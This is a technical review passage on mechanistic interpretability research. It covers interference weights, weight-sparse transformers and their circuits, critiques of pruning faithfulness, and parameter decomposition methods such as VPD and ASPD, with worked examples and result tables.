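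These estimates assume that the effects of removing weights add up, which they may not. If two weights both raise the logit of the right token, removing either one may barely harm the prediction because the other is still there, while removing both harms it a lot. The 2.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how a model pruned to that size would perform. The tests that removed 70% and 85% of the weights measured the combined effect of those removals.

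### The text and the choice of units

An explanation based on virtual weights depends on the inputs once we decide which weights to ignore, because effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over text from the training corpus. Virtual weights had seemed to offer a way to avoid that dependence. As with the terms of a functional ANOVA, the list of important weights can change with the inputs even if the weights stay the same.

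In the invented example, continuation A never occurred, and its weight of 2 was harmful. If A did occur, removing that weight would raise the loss by about 2 nats each time. If the probabilities stayed the same, A would only have to follow the token about once in 23,000 times for the weight to become helpful. A sample of text could easily miss something that rare, and A might be common in other kinds of text.

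Whether it is safe to ignore interference weights therefore depends on the purpose. They are real connections, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Someone studying such failures would want to keep them. For checking a model's alignment, Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to ignore them. They argue that interference is essentially noise that training had no reason to produce, but they aren't fully convinced and suggest that the feasibility of global analysis may depend on whether ignoring it is safe. Their argument makes sense for typical text but is less reassuring when the concern is how a model behaves in situations unlike its training.

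The other obstacle is the number of weights that remain. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the units they chose to connect, and suspect that a better way of scoring individual weights wouldn't help much. They suggest, for example, that the model might have a simple rule that tokens that end words lead to tokens that begin new ones. If there were 1,000 tokens of each kind, listing every connection would take a million weights. A single unit for "a word has just ended" would need only 1,000 weights in and 1,000 out. The million weights might all be helpful, so filtering by helpfulness wouldn't remove them.

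The parameter count is some evidence for this explanation. A model with 2.9 million parameters can't have learned tens of millions of independent connections, so the helpful virtual weights must repeat much of the same information. The original weights are a shorter description, but nobody has yet found units that make the description both short and readable, and there may be none for this model. The transcoder is also imperfect, because some of its features have several meanings, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the four attention heads do too.

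According to Turner and colleagues, splitting the model's weights into parameter components instead wouldn't avoid interference, because the components would still pass information through the same 256 dimensions. Larger models also have far too many pairs of features to test one at a time. A dictionary of 30 million features, the size of Ameisen and colleagues' largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has about 900 trillion ordered pairs.

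## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

The one-layer transformer had tens of millions of useful connections between its features, and training had never encouraged it to have fewer. Another option is to train a model with few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. They hoped a neuron with few connections would be easier to understand, because the model couldn't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

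Leo Gao explains the connection with interference in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. If we treat the model's own neurons and residual channels (single coordinates of an activation vector) as its features, then most pairs of features have no connection, and there are no interference weights to filter out. In an ordinary transformer, residual channels make poor units because one can mix them without changing what the network computes. In a weight-sparse model, mixing them would make zero weights nonzero, so the individual channels are more reasonable candidates.

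### Training and pruning

Most of the models resembled GPT-2 and had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by larger language models. After each training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 gives 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. They started training with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also limited activations to about one nonzero value in four.

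One part of the model stayed dense, a table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a simple meaning.

The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

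For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. The nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges were the nonzero weights between them. An on-off switch for each node either left its activation alone or fixed it at its average over the training text. A search then adjusted the switches to minimise

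task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

A node is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ. The researchers started λ at 0.0001 and tuned it for each model and task. An on-off switch has no slope that training can use, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Finally, they adjusted the number of nodes until the loss reached a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

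At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model in place severely damaged performance on the task.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), it starts from two residual channels, one for double quotes and one for single quotes. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that one neuron, D, is active on double quotes and the other, S, is active on single quotes.

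The neurons write to two more channels. One is positive on either kind of quote, and the other is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer reads both channels. It computes a key and a value for each token, and a query at the token where the string should end. The product of the query and a token's key determines how much attention that token receives, and the value is what the head copies from it.

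Here are the nine edges, with every weight simplified to 1 or −1:

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Double-quote channel | Neuron D | 1 |
| Single-quote channel | Neuron S | 1 |
| Neuron D | "Any quote" channel | 1 |
| Neuron S | "Any quote" channel | 1 |
| Neuron D | "Quote type" channel | 1 |
| Neuron S | "Quote type" channel | −1 |
| "Any quote" channel | Key | 1 |
| "Quote type" channel | Value | 1 |
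| Value | Output channel | 1 |

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and one of them opens a string with a double quote. At that token, D is 1 and S is 0, so the key is 1 + 0 = 1 and the value is 1 − 0 = 1. At the other nine tokens, the key and value are both 0. If the query is 6, the opening quote receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 9) ≈ 98% of the attention, and the head's output is 0.98, which favours a double quote. If the string opens with a single quote instead, the key is still 1 but the value is −1, so the output is −0.98, which favours a single quote.

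In the real model, the query is nearly constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed it. A constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

### In what sense the circuits are global

In the post that announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao called the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent" and emphasised that they go down to individual neurons and attention channels. The same nodes apply to every prompt in a task and every position in the text, and the edges are the model's own weights. The attribution graphs for Dallas and Austin, by contrast, recorded contributions on one prompt and took the attention patterns as given. The quote circuit shows why the head attends to the opening quote, and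 it can be used to calculate the output for an untested string.

Still, each circuit is global only for its task. The quote circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 edges in total. The task uses nine of them, and the other 32 may matter in other code. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the whole training distribution and found that some, but not all, kept the same meaning. One of the most consistent was the channel the attention head writes to, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere.

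Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a model's errors on new inputs. To choose between one closing bracket and two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets average only 0.05. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, even without any pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list made the model write two closing brackets where one was correct.

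This circuit took more work to understand. Its main channels have 283 edges, and the supporting parts, which the researchers did not describe, have another 1,217. The researchers were optimistic that someone could find the quote circuit from the weights without examples of the task, but thought the bracket circuit would be difficult to find this way.

### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks.

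In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more places to put each weight. But Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think it unlikely that anyone will train a leading model this way, and hope instead to build an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

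A sparse model might also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. When they changed the quote-type channel in a sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. They show that the two models share some representations, but not that they use the same circuits.

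*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weight matrices of already trained models, including one with 27 billion parameters, as products of sparse matrices, so no new model has to be trained. It reports a better tradeoff between circuit size and accuracy than learned sparse replacements give. But the units between these matrices are new, so the method loses the advantage of interpreting the model's own neurons.

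### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) first tested the pruning method by repeating the main experiment with small two-layer models trained on children's stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

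Drori then ran four tests of whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

Drori turned the pronoun task into a nonsense task by making the correct next word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes, so the two tasks do differ in circuit size, but the method can evidently build a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

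A pruned circuit can omit a step that the full model performs. In one full model, an attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's values were large on names and tiny elsewhere. Similarly, if the query in the simplified quote circuit were 0, each of the ten tokens would receive 10% of the attention, and the output would be 0.1 or −0.1, which still has the right sign. Someone who studied only that pruned circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the quote.

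Some nodes behave differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One node had negative activations on female names in the pruned circuit but positive activations on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

**New inputs.** In the task with two names, a typical sentence is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only sentences whose names had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. One full model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different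 starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched, so they had used the second name.

Normalisation helps explain how such small circuits succeed. Before each layer, the model divides its activations by their overall size. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the right token, and unrelated nodes together add 24 in a perpendicular direction. The vector (10, 24) has length 26, so the useful part becomes 10/26 ≈ 0.38. If pruning leaves only one of the ten nodes and none of the unrelated ones, the vector is (1, 0) and the useful part is 1, so one node now has a larger effect than all ten did before. When Drori kept the full model's divisor (26 in this example, which would make the useful part 1/26 ≈ 0.04), circuits had to be much larger. These larger circuits handled new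 inputs better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation isn't the only problem.

A commenter on Drori's post, apparently from Gao's team, praised the work and called the evidence about changed nodes and attention patterns very crisp. The commenter also questioned one difference in method. Drori had set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but the commenter's team had generally found that averages gave smaller ones. Drori acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but said that matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes.

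The criticism therefore applies most strongly to pruning for the smallest possible circuit. Drori doesn't conclude that sparse training itself is a mistake. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to correctly predict errors in the full model, a kind of evidence that Drori's circuits lacked. But they concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text instead of its average.

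### Vision transformers pruned after training

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether sparsity alone makes a network's decisions simpler. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from existing, conventionally trained image classifiers, then trained the remaining weights further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang used a search like Gao and colleagues' to find a circuit that reproduced the model's decisions about that class.

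The comparison dealt with several of Drori's concerns. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes. A limit on normalisation prevented a few nodes from having exaggerated effects. Zhang also trimmed the circuits of different models until they matched their models equally well.

The weights became more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. But the circuits didn't shrink. In the main model, dense circuits contained an average of 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes, and sparse circuits contained 15.6% to 15.9%. The sparse circuits had about a third or a ninth as many weights, but only because the whole network had lost weights. Without the limit on normalisation, the sparse circuits could look smaller than the dense ones.

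Zhang also checked that the dense circuits contained the weights needed to recognize each class. Removing 70% of the network's weights, without further training, reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit recovered 93% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%.

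This is compatible with the result for language models, because Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, when the network could still reorganise its computation. Zhang suggests that this is the crucial difference but didn't train a sparse vision model from the start. The study also raises a question about the 16-fold reduction, which counts edges. Sparse models have fewer edges between any given set of nodes, so some of the reduction could occur without the circuits having fewer nodes. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most cases, but didn't limit normalisation in that comparison.

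### What a single weight is for

To find a circuit, researchers first choose a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead asked whether one can describe a single weight's role over the whole training distribution. They limited the description to the inputs on which the weight matters, which they defined as those where removing it changes the model's predictions.

They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a sample of text, and found the places where its predictions changed most. They then gave these places, with eight tokens of context on each side, to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions intended to specify when the weight mattered. Each function f returns yes or no at every token.

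To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where f says yes, and measured how much of the damage this prevented. Let L be the loss of the intact model, L₀ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss when the weight is present only where f says yes. Then

recovery = (L₀ − L_f) / (L₀ − L)

The "inverse" is the same fraction when the weight is present only where f returns no. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. A function may return yes on at most half of the tokens, because one that always returned yes would otherwise get a perfect score. Under this rule, a function that answers at random scores at most about 0.5, and the researchers required a score of 0.75.

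One weight in the sparse code model mattered on the words "import" and "from". Removing it raised the average loss by 0.00042. A function that checked for those two words had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each weight's best function on text that had played no part in choosing it. For a stricter "robust" score, they repeated the test on ten more samples and required the average to be reliably high. They studied a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which is also dense. The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights they sampled:

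| Model | Original text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A workshop abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the results on new text, which are 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The full paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The robust score is the more cautious measure, and most nonzero weights fail it even in sparse models. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

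Some of the failures may come from limits on the descriptions allowed. For example, one weight in the quote circuit matters inside an open string. The best function that checked only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing functions to look back eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. Such functions would still be unable to describe roles that depend on meaning or on more distant text.

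Descriptions of weights can also add detail to a neuron's label. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron was most active on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". As expected, some of its positive input weights mattered on speech verbs, but several negative ones mattered on "thought", "believed" and similar words. The neuron's strongest activations don't show that these negative weights keep it from responding to verbs of thinking.

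We can know when a weight matters without knowing what it computes in those cases. The method can also miss weights that perform the same function as each other. The new text came from the same source as the old, so a description that passed on the new text might fail on other kinds of text.

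## Splitting a language model's weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained model into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be one mechanism, such as the one for closing brackets. A weight-sparse model may be easier to study, but researchers have to train it from scratch, and it isn't the model that people use.

Lee Sharkey, who helped develop the approach, has proposed defining a "feature" as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This definition gives sensible answers for the small networks that caused problems for sparse autoencoders. Of the two networks for coloured shapes, P's only mechanism responds to colour and Q's responds only to red squares, so *red square* is a feature of Q but not of P. Likewise, elephants and furriness can both be features of one model if different mechanisms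 respond to them.

Sharkey suggests that a network's mechanisms are therefore more fundamental than its representations. But his definition is useful only if researchers can identify mechanisms without already knowing the features.

### Many ways to split one matrix

The weights alone don't determine how to split them. The layer worked by hand at the start had a weight matrix W with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1). Here are two ways to write it as a sum:

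By rows: W = (1, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(2, 1)ᵀ

By columns: W = (1, 2)(1, 0)ᵀ + (−1, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix, meaning it has the form uvᵀ. It reads the number v · x from the input x and writes that multiple of u to the output. For x = (3, 1), the row components read 2 and 7 and write (2, 0) and (0, 7). The column components read 3 and 1 and write (3, 6) and (−1, 1). Both pairs of outputs add up to Wx = (2, 7).

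W can be split in infinitely many other ways, and parameter decomposition chooses among them based on which components are necessary on real inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are never both nonzero. On the input (3, 0), one column component receives 0, so we can remove it, but both row components are necessary. If every input is instead a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −2), one row component is enough for each input, while both column components are always necessary. The best split of the same weights therefore depends on the inputs.

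Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) recount how parameter decomposition developed in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, worked on toy models, but each component spanned the whole network and took as much memory to store as the model itself. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition switched to rank-one components and tested them by removing them at random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from 2026, also tests removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. It was the first version to decompose the weight matrices throughout a language model.

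### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, introduced VPD. Strictly, a rank-one matrix is a "subcomponent" in their terminology, and a full component can combine several from different layers. They rarely combined them, because single ones were usually interpretable, so "component" here means a single rank-one matrix. The method has four requirements:

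- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few components as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The sum is exact by construction, because the method keeps whatever the components miss as a leftover matrix:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

Training pushes Δ towards zero and always treats it as removable. W can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

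The researchers train a second network alongside the components to decide which ones matter. It predicts a "causal importance" g between 0 and 1 for every component at every position in the text, and a penalty on g keeps most predictions at zero. The network is a transformer that reads the model's activations from all layers and positions, including later positions. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model in the main experiment.

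The importance limits how far a removal can go. The method multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the component stays. If g is 0, then m can be anything from 0 (complete removal) to 1 (no change). Training minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with altered weights.

Thousands of components have too many combinations of r to try them all, so the researchers use two kinds of sample in training, with equal weight. One kind draws r at random, and the other uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r to make the predictions as bad as possible. Random sampling alone wasn't enough, because the adversary could still find removals that made the resulting model worse than random guessing.

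Removing components in any combination is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose component A raises a logit by 1 and component B lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 1, so the method has to count both as important.

Rank-one matrices are already simple, but one of them can still combine unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms write in the same direction u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ is also rank one. The researchers noticed components that seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. To discourage this, they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a component matters. With importances of 0 or 1, a component that matters on n tokens costs

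n log₂(1 + n)

One component that matters on eight tokens adds 25.4 to the loss, while two that each matter on four tokens add a total of 18.6. Without this penalty, the amount added would be eight either way, so separating the mechanisms would not reduce it. The researchers aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they describe finding a principled one as an open problem.

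### The lookup table

A useless decomposition can satisfy a weaker version of these requirements. Suppose a network consists of a single weight of 2, so that y = 2x, and the training data contain only x = 1 and x = 3. We could split the weight into a component of 2 that matters only for x = 1, another component of 2 that matters only for x = 3, and a component of −2 that never matters. They add up to 2, and keeping only the component that matters gives the right output for each input. But we have described one rule twice, and the description doesn't cover x = 5.

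Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this trick works for any network. For each training input, one can invent a component that produces the right output on that input, then add one final component to correct the sum. This produces a lookup table of the training data without anyone having to look inside the network.

Allowing removals in any combination rules out the lookup table. For x = 1, the component for x = 3 supposedly doesn't matter, so leaving it in shouldn't change the output. But leaving it in makes the total weight 4, so the output is 4 instead of 2.

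The same requirement is what would let local explanations add up to a global one. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of components that matter on inputs x₁ and x₂, and let f(x | S) be the network's output with only the components in S. If every combination of removals is harmless, then

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

One set of weights then accounts for both inputs. Researchers could keep adding inputs until they had explained bracket closing, then punctuation, and eventually the whole model. The pruned circuits in earlier studies are not guaranteed to combine in this way, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once.

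In one example from the decomposed language model, the number of components needed for a prediction depended heavily on the test. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">". The researchers pruned the components for this prediction in two ways. When they removed all the other components, 14 were enough, but the prediction failed completely once an adversary could put some of the others back. Pruning against an adversary left 158 components.

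The two tests also gave different results for the 158 components. The researchers removed the components that write the output of the second attention layer. The probability of ">" stayed near 1 when they also removed everything outside the set, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial removals. Removing the same components from the original model lowered it to 0.015, so the adversarial test was the better guide to the original model's behavior.

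But a perfectly robust decomposition might not be desirable. Suppose a model has 100 mechanisms that it isn't using on some input, and interference from superposition makes half of them add 0.01 to a logit and the other half subtract 0.01, so the effects cancel. An adversary could remove only the 50 that subtract, which would raise the logit by 0.5, and the method would then have to count all of them as important. To limit this, the researchers evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that must use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults rather than exploit the noise in one text. They don't know how much robustness the argument for adding up explanations requires.

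### Ten thousand components

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 components, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 components mattered at each position in the text, or between eight and nine per matrix.

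The next table gives the model's loss with different components in place and Δ left out. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
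| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model with only the important components has a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. It predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. By this measure, the short descriptions leave out much of what the model learned after that point.

The adversarial results are weaker. The predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83 nats when the adversary had 20 steps to choose which components to remove, by 3.84 with 80 steps, and by 40.2 with 320. A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8, so after 320 steps the altered model confidently predicts the wrong tokens. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components are therefore essential. The researchers think much better robustness is achievable, but we can't yet assume that explanations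 of the model's behavior on different inputs can be combined.

The components often made sense. In the second attention layer, one query component is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key component is active on the word "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is". Attention is hard to decompose with transcoders, which imitate MLP layers. Researchers have usually treated each attention head as a unit, but none of the query or key components in this layer was confined to one head. The largest query-key pair matters on nearly every token and makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had little effect.

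The researchers used an intruder test to compare the components with transcoder features. A language model sees several texts on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and must pick the odd one out. When the researchers counted only importances above 0.1, VPD's components did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

### Stable numbers, unstable components

Features tend to split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries. If the lookup-table argument is right, components shouldn't split this way. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many components available. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 each time (counted with a different threshold from the one that gave 9,972), and accuracy and sparsity barely changed. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion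 to dictionary size.

They also looked for individual features that had split. When they compared per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, 57% of the features in the smaller one matched more than one feature in the larger, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

That second comparison is less convincing than the first, because VPD's components may rarely match across runs. In runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average component's closest counterpart had a similarity of 0.48 in the direction it writes and 0.52 in the direction it reads. Untrained components scored 0.13. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the similarity was 0.81 with one transcoder per layer and 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders. So although the number of components is stable, which components appear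 depends considerably on the run.

The researchers don't consider this a decisive objection. Many different weights can implement the same function, and they suggest that a network may likewise have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a component from one run could still be a good unit for explaining the model, but it would not be the only correct description of the mechanism.

### The comparison with transcoders

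VPD at first appeared to give a better tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers with the active units of each method and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD for the same number of active units, and this held under three ways of counting them.

But VPD had an advantage in training because it learns from the model's final predictions, whereas an ordinary transcoder learns to imitate one layer at a time. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer did better. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 with 16 active features per layer, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

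These transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. When the first group received activations with errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for particular errors, which helps them reproduce the output but makes them a worse account of what each layer does. VPD's components are pieces of the original matrices, and their outputs pass through the original nonlinear functions, so they are less able to learn a computation that differs from the original model's.

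### Rewriting emoticons by hand

If a component is a mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour and leave the others alone. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". A simple rule about the colon wouldn't work, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

They found several components in the third layer that were active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, and picked one. They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with a multiple of the direction for the token "o":

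new u = −α × (direction for "o")

The minus sign is there because v · x is negative for this component at emoticons. For example, if v · x is −2 and α is 3, the edited component adds 6 times the direction for "o". The edit raised the probability of "o" at emoticons.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters, small trained matrices added to the same layer. An adapter trained on ten examples caused fewer unwanted changes than the hand edit within 20 tokens of an emoticon, but more in other text. With 947 examples, the adapter did better than the hand edit in both places. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this task because the model had a few components specific to emoticons.

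The edit is still good evidence about what the component does, because the change was worked out in advance from the component's two directions. It isn't yet a reason to prefer hand edits to fine-tuning when labelled examples are available. In this case, even the labelled examples came from the decomposition, which had located the emoticons.

### Tying components to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that parameter decomposition needs to make more use of activations. A matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights don't show which of them correspond to mechanisms the model uses. They also consider the model's final output a poor training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model, because the signal has to pass back through every later layer.

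Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties each component to one feature in a sparse dictionary of activations. The component is switched on exactly when its feature is active. With gₖ equal to 1 when feature k is active and 0 otherwise, the output of the matrix becomes

ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Training minimises the difference between ŷ and the matrix's real output, Wx. It also minimises the error in reconstructing the model's residual stream from the same features, which keeps the switches meaningful as a description of the activations.

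A transcoder trained on a single matrix is a special case of this formula, in which each component reads the same direction that switches it on. ASPD lets the two directions differ. Because the formula covers both methods, the boundary between decomposing activations and decomposing weights is less sharp than it sounds.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. In Gemma-2-2B it was the output matrix of an MLP layer, and in Qwen-3-8B the output matrix of an attention layer. They used three tests:

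- **Intruder:** how often a language model picks out the text on which a component isn't active, where 0.2 is chance.
- **Overlap:** how many of the tokens that activate one component also activate another, from 0 to 1. Lower is better.
- **Editing:** how well removing a few components from the matrix singles out a target feature, relative to removing the same number at random. A score of 1 is no better than random. The target features came from a separately trained sparse autoencoder.

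| Model and method | Intruder | Overlap | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, ASPD | 0.57 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, VPD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on these larger models. In GPT-2 small, the third model, it scored 0.37 on the intruder test, and 0.53 when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The same filter barely helped on Gemma and Qwen. Training VPD to match both the matrix's output and the model's predictions improved its intruder scores a little, but they remained far below ASPD's.

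These results are a serious problem for using VPD on large models, though the comparison has limits. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves and used the same importance penalty for all three models, a setting that Bushnaq and colleagues warn often needs retuning. Adjusting the penalty automatically didn't solve the problem, but other settings might. VPD may also work poorly on a single matrix, because the rest of a large model can compensate for much of the damage to that matrix. The final predictions then provide little training signal.

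The editing scores are also relative. Even for ASPD on Qwen, only about 5% of the total change in features fell on the target. The target was an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so components score higher if they line up with features of the activations. As the small networks showed, these aren't always features of the model.

ASPD doesn't rule out the lookup table either. Its training tests only one combination, in which every inactive component is off, and its components don't have to add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues added random removals to the transcoder version, but its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.22. They still believe that being able to remove components in any combination is valuable, but leave how to achieve this in their method to future work.

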